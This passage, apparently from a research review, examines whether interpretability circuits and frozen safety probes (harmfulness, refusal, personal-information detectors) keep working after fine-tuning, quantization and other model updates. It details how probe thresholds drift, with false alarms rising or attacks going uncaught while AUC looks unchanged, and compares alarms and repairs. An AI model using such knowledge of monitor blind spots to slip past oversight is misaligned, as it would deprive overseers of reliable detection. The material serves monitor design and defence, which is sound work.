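The researchers measured the rate of change separately for components and connections. On the three main tasks, the rate for connections was two to three times as high as for components. Connections also changed more in the two larger models they tested. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components.

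The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does. Suppose each component has five connections, and noise in the extraction independently removes each connection with a 20% chance. On average, 20% of connections disappear, but only 0.03% of components do. Connections could therefore change much more than components even if the network stayed the same.

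The closest thing to a null comparison was a robustness test in which the researchers altered 10% to 90% of the problems and extracted the circuit again. The circuits changed less in the trained models than in a model with random weights, so they reflect something the models learned. To show that fine-tuning rewired the network, the researchers would also need to compare the change between checkpoints with the change between two extractions from the same checkpoint.

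There is some indirect evidence that the changes are meaningful. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with extra trainable weights in the five layers whose connections had changed most. Accuracy on number sequences averaged 92.2% over five seeds, compared with 81.7% when they added the extra weights to five random layers instead. On multiplication and division, the gain was only half a percentage point. They list separate learning rates for the chosen layers but not for the random ones, so different training settings may explain part of the gain.

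The two studies' findings about the networks may be compatible. Prakash and colleagues measured how much the old heads still accounted for, while letting the connections between them change freely. Wang and colleagues compared lists of connections from separate extractions. If Goat's 175 heads include all 72 of Llama's, the Jaccard index between the two circuits is only 0.41, even though the old heads retain 89% of Goat's accuracy. In both studies, most of the original components stayed in the circuit.

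There could still be a real difference between the tasks. Before fine-tuning, Llama already found the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% by chance, and its fine-tuning data contained no box problems. Pythia started out much weaker at most of the maths tasks and was trained on them directly, so it may have needed more new connections. Wang and colleagues could test this by measuring how faithful Pythia's original circuit is to the fine-tuned model.

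### From next-token prediction to diffusion

Some post-training changes a model far more than ordinary fine-tuning does. For example, developers can convert a trained autoregressive model into a masked diffusion model instead of training one from scratch. An autoregressive model adds one token at a time, whereas a masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) studies two such conversions, from Qwen2.5-7B to Dream and from Llama-2-7B to DiffuLLaMA.

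The researchers used four tasks. A model can solve two of them from the preceding text: indirect object identification and choosing a year later than the one in the prompt. The other two depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and in semantic infilling, it supplies a missing phrase. For each model and task, the researchers kept the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated effects. They then calculated the Jaccard index between the two models' sets of connections and the average layer of the components involved, weighted by estimated effect.

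| Task | Overlap, Qwen pair | Overlap, Llama pair | Average layer, Qwen pair | Average layer, Llama pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.193 | 0.088 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 0.054 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 0.032 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.225 | 0.018 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves the old mechanism on the first two tasks and reorganizes it on the others. The average layers support this conclusion. For Countdown in the Qwen pair, the 95% interval for the shift in average layer was −12.2 to −11.1 layers. The general pattern was the same whether the researchers kept 50 connections or 1,000.

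The overlaps fit less well, since infilling had a higher overlap than indirect objects in the Qwen pair. Models with low overlap can also still share important connections. An index of 0.193 means the two models shared about 324 of their 1,000 connections. Disabling the shared connections reduced accuracy on indirect objects to 28%, while disabling the same number of other connections left it at 92% on average over five random draws.

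Whether the later-year task shows a break depends on the tolerance. Its average layer moved by 4.3 in one pair and 5.6 in the other, which would count as a break in both pairs with a tolerance of four layers and in neither with a tolerance of six. For indirect objects, the shift of 2.9 layers in the Qwen pair was also clearly different from zero, although Kong and colleagues reasonably treat it as small.

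The cause of the shifts is uncertain because, as the researchers acknowledge, conversion changed the training data and the way the model produces answers as well as the training objective. An autoregressive model trained further on the same data would be a useful control. The researchers also used only prompts that both models in a pair answered correctly, which excluded about 80% of the Countdown problems. Despite these limits, the largest estimated effects did move to much earlier layers on Countdown and infilling in both pairs.

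### Predicting a circuit before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning changes circuits in a regular way, researchers might be able to predict the new circuit from the old weights. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) tried this in *Beyond Static Interpretability*. They first fine-tuned the model with 1% of the data and 1% of the normal learning rate, which changed the weights by Δθ. They then assumed that full fine-tuning would move the weights K times as far in the same direction.

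Let E(θ) be a component's estimated patching effect with weights θ, and let S(θ) be the rate at which E changes as the weights change. The prediction is

E(after) ≈ E(θ) + ½ × [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] × KΔθ

The researchers average the starting and final rates of change and multiply the result by the distance. For example, if a component's effect starts at 0.02 and grows by 0.001 per step at first and 0.003 per step at the end, the predicted effect after 50 steps is 0.02 + 0.002 × 50 = 0.12.

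The predictions were averaged over ten values of K. For logic, sentiment and arithmetic tasks on Mistral-7B, about 30 of the 50 highest-ranked components were also in the top 50 of a fully fine-tuned model. The rankings included more than 2,000 components, so choosing 50 at random would have matched about one.

Chen and colleagues chose the range of K for each task by comparing the predictions with that same fully fine-tuned model, so the predictions aren't yet a genuine forecast. The range was 10 to 80 for logic and arithmetic, and 1 to 10 for sentiment. They also trained a small network to predict K, but again used overlap with the fine-tuned model as the training target. A fairer test would choose K using some tasks and make predictions for others.

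The number of matches is also a crude measure. The ten largest components accounted for nearly 90% of the total estimated effect, so most of the top 50 contributed little. The target model may not have learned arithmetic well. In the comparison of methods, full fine-tuning scored 16% in one setup and 72% in another on arithmetic questions with seven possible answers.

The predictions helped the researchers choose which weights to train. When they updated only the 20% of weights with the largest estimated effects, arithmetic accuracy reached 56% using effects calculated on the original model, 87% using the slightly fine-tuned model alone, and 99% using the predicted effects. A circuit from before fine-tuning can therefore be a poor guide to where a model will learn a new task.

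### Which results hold up

None of these studies reports setting a tolerance for change in advance. They also differ in their baselines and in how many training runs they covered.

| Change in weights | Main baseline | Training runs | Conclusion that holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia pretraining | Effect of all heads that could contribute | One per model size | Heads can change while the steps of a computation persist |
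| Switch to OpenWebText | Evenly spread attention | One | The same heads kept their attention pattern after a mild change of data |
| Entity tracking | Random sets of heads | Three fine-tunes of one model | The old circuit still did most of the work |
| Arithmetic | Altered problems; a model with random weights | Three base models | Most components stayed; how much rewiring took place is uncertain |
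| Conversion to diffusion | Resampled prompts; random connections | Two pairs of models | Estimated effects moved to earlier layers on two tasks |
| Predicted circuits | Fully fine-tuned model | Several tasks, mainly on one model | A small update shows which components will matter better than the original weights do |

The best examples for future work to follow are Xu's repeated tests of the same attention heads and Prakash and colleagues' test of a previously identified circuit in new models.

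### Shared invariances and loss barriers

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) defines a mechanism by the input properties a model relies on, without naming any components. Suppose one image classifier recognizes birds by their shape and another by the sky behind them. Both may score equally well on ordinary photographs, but replacing the backgrounds will reduce only the second one's accuracy.

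Formally, the researchers choose a set of possible changes to the input, such as a new background or a new shape. Let I(θ) be the changes that do not increase the loss of a model with weights θ. Two models are mechanistically similar if

I(θ₁) = I(θ₂)

The result depends on which changes the researchers include. This definition is also much broader than one based on circuits. Xu's six models could count as similar if they all relied on the code in the text, even though they used different attention heads to retrieve it.

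Lubana and colleagues connect this definition to the loss at weights between the two models:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, for t from 0 to 1

There is a barrier between two models if the loss at some point on the straight line between their weights is higher than the weighted average of the losses at its ends. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not what it computes, so researchers may need to match the two models' units first. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains after matching, the models are mechanistically different. They show that the conjecture holds for a simplified network with one hidden layer and provide experimental evidence for larger networks.

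The main experiments used image classifiers trained on small photographs, many of which contained a box whose position revealed the correct class. The classifiers were then fine-tuned on photographs without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, there was usually no barrier between the old and new weights, and the classifiers still relied on the box when it was present. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the classifiers stopped relying on the box.

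A barrier also appeared when every original photograph had contained a box, even with a small learning rate. In that case, fine-tuning could not build on anything the classifier had learned about the objects. This fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning changes a model's mechanisms more when the model starts with little ability at the task.

Ordinary accuracy can hide these differences. In one test, 60% of the original training photographs had a box that indicated the answer. After standard fine-tuning, a classifier got 75.7% of photographs without boxes right. But when the researchers kept the box and swapped the photograph behind it, the classifier still gave the answer the box indicated 83.4% of the time. They fine-tuned another classifier with a method that creates a barrier and encourages the model to ignore the box. Its accuracy without boxes was almost the same, 74.1%,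 but it followed the box only 8.8% of the time, which is about chance. These figures are averages over three seeds.

The absence of a barrier does not show that two models use the same mechanism. Take a model that predicts

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and suppose that x₁, x₂ and y are always equal in the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give perfect predictions, and so does every point between them, such as (0.5, 0.5). There is no barrier, but one model uses only x₁ and the other only x₂. If x₂ later becomes random, the first model still works and the second fails. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions and suggest that they arise when the two mechanisms are similarly complex.

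An engineer can check for a barrier by measuring the loss at a few points between the old and new weights, without knowing anything about the model's circuits. A barrier is a good reason to test the old circuit again, though its absence doesn't justify skipping that test.

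## Frozen probes after a model update

Testing an old probe on a new checkpoint is easier than testing an old circuit, because it only requires running labelled prompts through the new model and scoring the activations. Researchers have therefore tested frozen probes across many more updates than they have circuits. Their results differ widely, partly because they used different updates, tasks and layers, and partly because the usual measure, AUC, can stay the same even when an alarm that uses the probe stops working.

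### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan ran the largest of these tests on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes detected four properties of a prompt: whether it was harmful, whether the stakes were high, whether it contained personal information, and whether the model should refuse it. Each probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. Another three were LoRA fine-tunes, one each on general instructions, safety and the removal of personal data. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. With thin matrices of the size Duan used, adapting a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix requires training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Three other updates merged those additions permanently into W. The last was QLoRA, which trains the same kind of addition on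 top of a quantized model.

Duan tested every available combination of model, property and update at six layers, with five probes trained on different subsamples of the prompts. Three kinds of quantized model were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations, or cells. Before the full run, Duan defined a big drop as a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 and a failure as an AUC below 0.70. Only probes that started with an AUC of 0.75 or higher counted.

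| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, common 8-bit and 4-bit formats | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, two other weight-only methods | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

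At any tolerance from 0.03 to 0.07, quantization caused big drops in fewer than 7% of cells, while each kind of fine-tuning caused them in more than 35%, so the gap doesn't depend on the exact tolerance. But the 2,520 cells are not independent, because the five probes in each group shared most of their training prompts and all their test prompts, and the merged models contained the same fine-tunes as the unmerged ones. The fine-tuning results therefore rest mainly on four fine-tunes of each of two models, and the published confidence intervals are too narrow.

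QLoRA's higher rate is also hard to interpret because Duan used QLoRA only with safety data, while the LoRA average includes general and privacy data. The harmfulness probes were stable after the privacy fine-tune and deteriorated mainly after the safety fine-tunes, so the choice of data may explain some of the difference.

Duan suggests that quantization does little damage because it is designed to preserve the model's outputs, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change them. A direct measurement in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) fits this explanation. In a small Qwen model, the refusal directions computed before and after simulated quantization had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with 8-bit weights and 0.965 with 4-bit weights.

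Some disagreement would occur by chance, because the researcher estimates both directions from a limited number of prompts. If a researcher splits n harmful and n harmless prompts into two halves and computes a direction from each, the expected cosine is about

1 / (1 + 4d / (nρ²))

where d is the number of dimensions and ρ is the distance between the two classes, measured in standard deviations of a single activation. With Varshney's 89 prompts per class, 1,536 dimensions and a ρ of 61, this gives 0.982 for a model that has not changed at all. Two halves compared within the 4-bit model itself had an average cosine of 0.980. The measured 0.965 was below the range that Varshney allowed for noise, so the direction had probably rotated. But a cosine of 0.965 is an angle of only 15 degrees, which would cost a frozen probe about 3.5% of the separation between the classes if the noise were equal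 in all directions.

### Why some probes are more fragile

The four kinds of probe deteriorated by very different amounts. The table covers all twelve updates, and its lost-separation column is a rough calculation from Duan's medians. The calculation assumes that scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes. An AUC of A then corresponds to a separation of √2 × Φ⁻¹(A) standard deviations, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

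| Property | Median AUC before | Median change | Separation lost | Big drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 31% | 57.1% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 12% | 35.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 12% | 21.0% |
| Should be refused | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 7.9% |

A fixed tolerance for AUC allows a larger loss of separation in probes whose AUC starts near 1. If the refusal probe had also lost 31% of its separation, its AUC would have fallen only from 0.993 to 0.953. Measured by separation, the harmfulness and high-stakes probes were about equally fragile.

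The probes for personal information were still clearly the worst. Almost all of their big drops came after fine-tuning, when more than 80% of them crossed the threshold. Duan offers two possible reasons. The model may encode narrow details, such as whether a text contains a phone number, in directions that vary little and are easily disturbed. Some of the fine-tunes also changed how the model handles personal data. The second reason cannot fully explain the drops, because a fine-tune on refusals left the refusal probes comparatively stable.

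### Why refitted probes recover

For 42 cells, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model and calculated

recovery = (refitted AUC − frozen AUC) / (original AUC − frozen AUC)

with both the refitted and frozen probes tested on the updated model. The median was 0.981. If a frozen probe had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a refitted one would typically reach 0.948. So the updated models still encoded these properties in a form that a linear probe could use, but the old coefficients no longer fitted it well. This is the rotated-feature case described earlier, not the loss of a feature.

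Refitting requires labelled prompts. Duan also tried a repair without labels, running the same prompts through both models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. The original probe can then be used on the mapped activations. Of the 216 cells in this experiment, 111 had deteriorated enough to need repair, and the map repaired all of them.

The map had to recover only half the loss or bring AUC above 0.70 to count as a success. This standard was lenient, and the results far exceeded it. The map recovered 92% to 102% of the loss for personal information probes and 99% to 111% for harmfulness probes. Maps fitted to randomly mismatched prompts made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two sets of activations.

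Duan also tried to predict which probes would deteriorate, using only information available before the update, such as the property, the layer and the original probe's performance. For families of updates excluded from its training data, the predictor's output had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of past averages. The predictions are accurate enough to decide which probes to recheck first, but not to replace rechecking.

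### Probes that survived larger updates

Tsatsos studied much heavier training and reached a more optimistic conclusion. The frozen probes detected harmful requests in four base models. On XSTest, the set of deliberately similar safe and unsafe prompts, their AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 after DeepSeek's reasoning fine-tune and by −0.006 to +0.027 after the developer's own chat training. On prompts from another benchmark, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

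The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had nevertheless rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. In the reasoning models, directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by similar amounts. The angle did not predict the change in AUC. If rotation had been the only problem and the noise had been equal in all directions, the frozen probes would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation available in the reasoning models. They kept 88% to 98%, possibly because some of the rotation was in directions the probes gave little weight.

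The frozen probes still did worse than probes refitted on the new model, by 0.006 to 0.034 AUC. Training had made harmful requests easier to detect, so a refitted probe always beat the original probe on the original model. Comparing a frozen probe only with its old AUC therefore understates the gap. For the Llama reasoning model, the frozen probe's AUC was 0.011 below its old value but 0.034 below the refitted probe's.

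Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, also found that the results of frozen and refitted probes changed differently after pretraining. Their probes identified which task a prompt had assigned to which name.

Probes can also remain useful through much of pretraining. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Their best probe was a small neural network that took activations from every layer as input. Trained on the OLMo-3-7B checkpoint at step 200,000, it had an AUC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the last one. On Apertus-8B, the AUC of a probe trained at step 400,000 fell from 0.78 to 0.74 by step 2,627,000, where a newly trained probe reached 0.79.

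Another of their designs trained LoRA additions for the monitored model, and its score fell from 0.67 to 0.57 over the same OLMo checkpoints. The researchers suggest these additions were tied to the model's exact weights. Ordinary linear probes averaged only 0.58 on the checkpoint used to train them, so there was little performance to lose.

The small network's stability may be weaker evidence about the model's activations than it seems. Some questions are hard at every checkpoint, so a probe could rank questions well by recognizing the difficult ones. An experiment with damaged weights supports this suspicion. When the researchers added strong random noise to the weights of one checkpoint, the model's average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's average prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46, so it greatly overestimated how many questions the model would answer correctly. The probe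 still ranked the questions well, with an AUC of 0.76, down from 0.79.

### Why the results differ

The amount of training does not explain the disagreement between Duan and Tsatsos. DeepSeek's fine-tune was far larger than a typical LoRA fine-tune, yet it degraded the frozen probes' performance less.

The choice of task explains some of the difference between Duan's and Tsatsos's results. Probes for personal information account for 360 of Duan's 768 big drops, and Tsatsos studied only harmful requests. Duan's refusal probes used the same XSTest prompts as Tsatsos and were the most stable of the four. Even if all the refusal probes' big drops came after fine-tuning, they would make up only 12% of the fine-tuned cells.

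Frozen probes are not always stable on XSTest prompts. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used these prompts to test Qwen models fine-tuned on refusals with LoRA. Ordinary frozen probes lost roughly 0.05 to 0.10 AUC after fine-tuning, averaged over layers.

The choice of layer is another likely reason. Duan counted six fixed layers equally, whereas Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on the base model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), AUC at the best layer never changed by more than 0.0058 across the main set of released updates, but at other layers it fell by as much as 0.106.

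The choice of tokens used for the activation may matter too. Duan used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain text, and Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt. When Shire and Kim switched to the last position and chose the best layer again, one AUC change grew to −0.048.

These differences do not fully explain the gap between the results. Shire and Kim also ran LoRA fine-tunes, and the median change in AUC at the best layer was only about −0.009, a quarter of Duan's. Their model, prompts and training data all differed from Duan's, and they could not tell which of these made the change smaller.

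### How AUC can miss a failure

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but an alarm also needs a threshold. Suppose scores for harmless and harmful prompts are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with means of 0 and 3 respectively. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false positives. If an update raises every score by 1, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new harmless mean, so the false positive rate rises to about 9%, even though the AUC is unchanged.

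| Change in scores | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| All rise by 1 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
| All fall by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| All multiplied by 1.5 | 6% | 93% | 0.98 |

A company that receives 100,000 harmless prompts a day would go from 1,000 false alarms to about 9,200, and a check based on AUC would not detect the problem. If the scores fell instead, there would be hardly any false alarms, so the company might not notice that it was missing most of the attacks.

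Tsatsos found shifts of this kind despite the stable AUCs. At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

Shire and Kim tested frozen probes across 16 updates to public models with up to 9 billion weights. For each update, they trained a harmfulness probe on the older model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the newer model. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, which gave 18 main results at the best layer. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of these results and fell by at least half in one.

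| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tune | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, first fine-tune to second | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
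| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio of 17.4 differs from 15.12 ÷ 1.01 because it is an average over many random splits of the prompts. Duan's criteria would not have counted any of the 18 results as a big drop or a failure. Comparing whole layers would not have given a reliable warning either. For the two Llama base models, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

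Eight of the nine results in the first group of updates crossed the twofold limit, compared with three of nine in the second. Most updates in the first group turned a base model into a chat model, while the second group mainly compared chat models with each other. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, and they warn that the design cannot separate the effect of the first round of chat training from that of the prompt format. For the second group, the choice between averaging over the user's message and using only the last token changed which updates crossed the limit.

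In a cleaner comparison, Shire and Kim used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral 7B on general instructions and on two sets of safety data, with the same number of steps for each. Averaged over layers and measured on a log scale, the safety data moved the false-positive rate five to seven times as far from its target as the general instructions did. The damage was greatest after 25 steps and smaller after 400, so a short fine-tune is not necessarily safe. However, each dataset had only one training run. One of the safety datasets also overlapped with the test prompts, but the other did not and caused similar damage.

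### Three alarms compared

An engineer could try to detect these failures in several ways. Shire and Kim compared three alarms that need no new labels:

- The AUC rule reports a problem if AUC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. It uses labelled prompts kept from before the update.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of scores on stored harmless prompts before and after the update.
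- The estimated-rate check uses only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those scores, and treats them as normally distributed.

For a threshold T, the last of these calculates

estimated ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

with 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. It reports a problem if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. If the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1, the estimated false-positive rate at a threshold of 2.33 goes from 1% to 4.8%, and the alarm sounds.

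The researchers tested the alarms on 156 cells, which covered many layers for the first group of updates. They counted a cell as damaged if the false-positive rate on separate harmless prompts had at least doubled or halved. On average, about 103 cells met this criterion. They also tried counting how many stored prompts exceeded the threshold before and after the update.

| Alarm | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
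|---|---|---|
| AUC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count on stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The AUC rule failed because it tests the wrong quantity. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's null hypothesis is that the score distribution has not changed at all, so the test can flag real changes that are too small to matter by the researchers' definition. With 1,000 stored prompts, a 5% test rejects once normal scores have shifted by about 0.15 standard deviations, but a false-positive rate of 1% doesn't double until the shift reaches 0.27. The estimated-rate check allows for these small changes.

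The difference in false alarms would matter even more if damage were rare. If only one in ten updates damaged the threshold and the alarms performed as in the table, about 19% of the alarms from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would be correct, compared with 50% of those from the estimated-rate check.

Direct counting is noisy because, at a target of 1%, only about ten of the 1,000 stored prompts exceed the threshold. If an update raises the true rate to 1.9%, just below the limit, the new count will reach 20 or more by chance roughly 40% of the time. The estimated-rate check reduces this noise by using all 1,000 scores, but it assumes a normal distribution. A larger set of stored prompts would make direct counting more reliable.

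The change in spread also mattered. Shire and Kim adjusted the old scores to have the new mean and standard deviation, then calculated the resulting false-positive rate. The rate had changed by a factor of more than 1.5 in 120 cells, and this method predicted the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 103 of them. Adjusting only the mean did so in 32. In the second group of updates, for which they had preregistered their predictions, adjusting both succeeded in 90% of 63 cells, but in only 17 of the 22 where the rate had clearly changed.

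The comparison of alarms is limited because its 156 cells come from only seven updates, and neighbouring layers are likely to behave alike. The estimated-rate check did badly on some individual updates, missing about two-thirds of the few damaged layers in Qwen2.5. On the LoRA fine-tunes, it flagged 96% of damaged cells and cleared 99% of the others. But when the researchers removed test prompts that had appeared in the training data, the share cleared in the safety fine-tunes fell to 78%, and they could not explain why. All of these checks also depend on nobody having designed the update to defeat them.

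### What each repair restores

Resetting the threshold is the simplest repair. The engineer runs the stored harmless prompts through the new model and picks the score that 1% of them exceed. In the first group of updates, this brought the average false-positive rates Shire and Kim measured back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. The new threshold will be right only if the stored prompts resemble the harmless prompts the company receives.

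Resetting the threshold does not necessarily restore the old detection rate. Before the Mistral update, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts in one dataset. After the update it caught 79.1%, but only because it also flagged 15% of harmless ones. Resetting the threshold reduced detection to 35.1%. In most of the other cases, detection stayed close to its old level or improved.

Realigning the activations restored AUC in Duan's experiments, but it did not reliably restore the false-positive rate in Shire and Kim's. They tried Procrustes alignment and ridge regression, which fits a general linear map and penalizes large coefficients. In the first group of updates, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in six of nine cases with Procrustes and in all nine with ridge regression. Both methods minimize the average error over all activations, but the false-positive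 rate depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores.

| Repair | What it needs | AUC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Stored harmless prompts | Unchanged | Back to target |
| Realign activations | Unlabelled prompts run through both models | Mostly restored | Often still wrong |
| Refit the probe | Labelled prompts | Mostly restored | Needs a new threshold |

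Another repair recalculates the averages and standard deviations used to standardize the activations before the probe scores them. It worked fairly well when half the prompts were harmful, as in the probe's original training set. With ordinary traffic, which was 99% harmless, it gave false-positive rates about 5 to 24 times the target. Recalculating on such traffic moves the zero point to the average harmless activation, which in training was well below zero along the harmful direction. This raises the scores of harmless prompts.

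To choose between repairs, Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones for the same prompts. A shifted intercept with a slope near 1 means the scores have all moved by a similar amount. A weaker signal gives a lower slope and more scatter around the line. In simulated data, shifting all the scores cut accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55% without changing AUC, and a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When Varshney instead weakened the signal relative to the noise, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37%.

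Researchers may also be able to build probes that need less repair. Bakker and Louizos describe each prompt by the angles between its activation and those of a few hundred fixed "anchor" prompts, then train the probe on the angles. Rotating the whole activation space leaves these angles unchanged. After model updates, these probes kept more of their performance than ordinary ones.

The method can also transfer a probe to a separately trained model with a different number of units, because the new model only has to process the same anchors. When probes predicted the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, transferred probes had an average AUC of 95.9% on one dataset, compared with 96.2% for probes trained and tested on the same model. On two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the average was 72.5% for transferred probes and 89.1% for same-model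 probes. Anchors therefore reduce the damage from some changes, but the engineer still has to test the probe and check its threshold on each new model.

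## Changes of input with the weights held fixed

A network with fixed weights always computes the same function. If a finding about it fails in deployment, either the new prompts use other parts of the network, or the finding was too broad and never held for prompts of that kind. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that ablation and patching support claims about average effects over the tested prompts. For example, an experiment showing that an attention head copies names in English prompts is still correct if the head does not copy them in Chinese prompts.

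### Changed regressors and changed relationships

Economists distinguish a change in the regressors (the explanatory variables) from a change in their relationship to the outcome. For example, household incomes can rise while each extra pound of income still goes with 80 pence of extra spending. A test for a break in the slope should then find none. But *Testing for structural change in conditional models* (Hansen, 2000) showed that a change in the regressors can distort such tests, because the usual critical values for the largest-F and Nyblom tests assume that the regressors behave the same way throughout the sample.

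For example, suppose a researcher regresses a patching effect on prompt length, and the variance of prompt length is nine times as large in the second half of the data as in the first. The second half then holds 90% of the information about the slope. A search over the middle 70% of dates starts when 3% of that information has accumulated and ends at 73%, instead of starting at 15% and ending at 85%. This raises the false-alarm rate only from 5% to a little over 6%, but trends in the regressors can raise it more.

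Hansen's solution, the fixed-regressor bootstrap, is a form of the wild bootstrap, which O'Reilly and Whelan also recommended. The analyst fits the regression with a break at the best-fitting date, randomly rescales its residuals to create artificial series without a break, and regresses each series on the real regressors in their original order. The analyst rejects stability if the largest F in the real data exceeds the largest F in 95% of the artificial series.

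*Inference under random limit bootstrap measures* (2019) showed that one of Hansen's theorems is mistaken, because the simulated distribution depends on the particular regressors even in large samples. It also proved that the test still has the right false-alarm rate in large samples.

The bootstrap doesn't help if the regression has the wrong shape. If y always equals x², the best straight line has a slope of 1 for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a slope of 3 for inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, even though the relationship between x and y is the same.

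A regression can also break because it includes an effect of the outcome as a regressor. If a regression of spending on income includes credit-card debt, a change in lending rules can alter both coefficients, even though income affects spending as before. Huang, Peters and Pfister therefore test every subset of the regressors and report a change in the mechanism only if all the subsets show a break. In this example, the regression on income alone would stay stable, so they would report no change. Ten regressors have 1,024 subsets, which is manageable, but 4,096 activations have far too many subsets to test.

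### How changing traffic misleads a monitor

Suppose a probe wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless general questions and 5.5% of harmless questions about computer security. If security questions make up 10% of harmless traffic, the overall false-positive rate is 1%. If their share rises to 30%, the overall rate rises to 2%, even though the probe's false-positive rate on each kind of question is unchanged.

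The engineer can check this explanation by reweighting the new prompts to match the old mix. Each security question gets a weight of 10/30 and each general question a weight of 90/70, which brings the rate back to 1%. Unequal weights reduce precision, so 1,000 reweighted prompts give an estimate about as precise as 840 ordinary ones would. Reweighting cannot adjust for a property that nobody recorded, or for a kind of prompt that was absent from the old traffic. Whatever the cause, the company still has twice as many false alarms to review.

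Another check is to run the same stored prompts every day. With fixed weights, a probe's scores on these prompts should change only through numerical noise, which arises when the server processes prompts in different batches or at a different precision. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes under such conditions and found the noise harmless as long as the input stayed the same, but the model's generated text varied with the server's settings. If a probe reads responses as well as prompts, the engineer should store the responses too instead of regenerating them each day.

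### Circuits across kinds of input

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) measured how much a circuit changes between versions of one task. For each of the about 79,000 connections in Gemma 2 2B, Sun calculated the average change in performance after disabling it. Sun ranked the connections by this effect, which avoids having to decide which ones belong to the circuit, and compared the rankings for 64 kinds of addition problem, with one to eight digits in each number.

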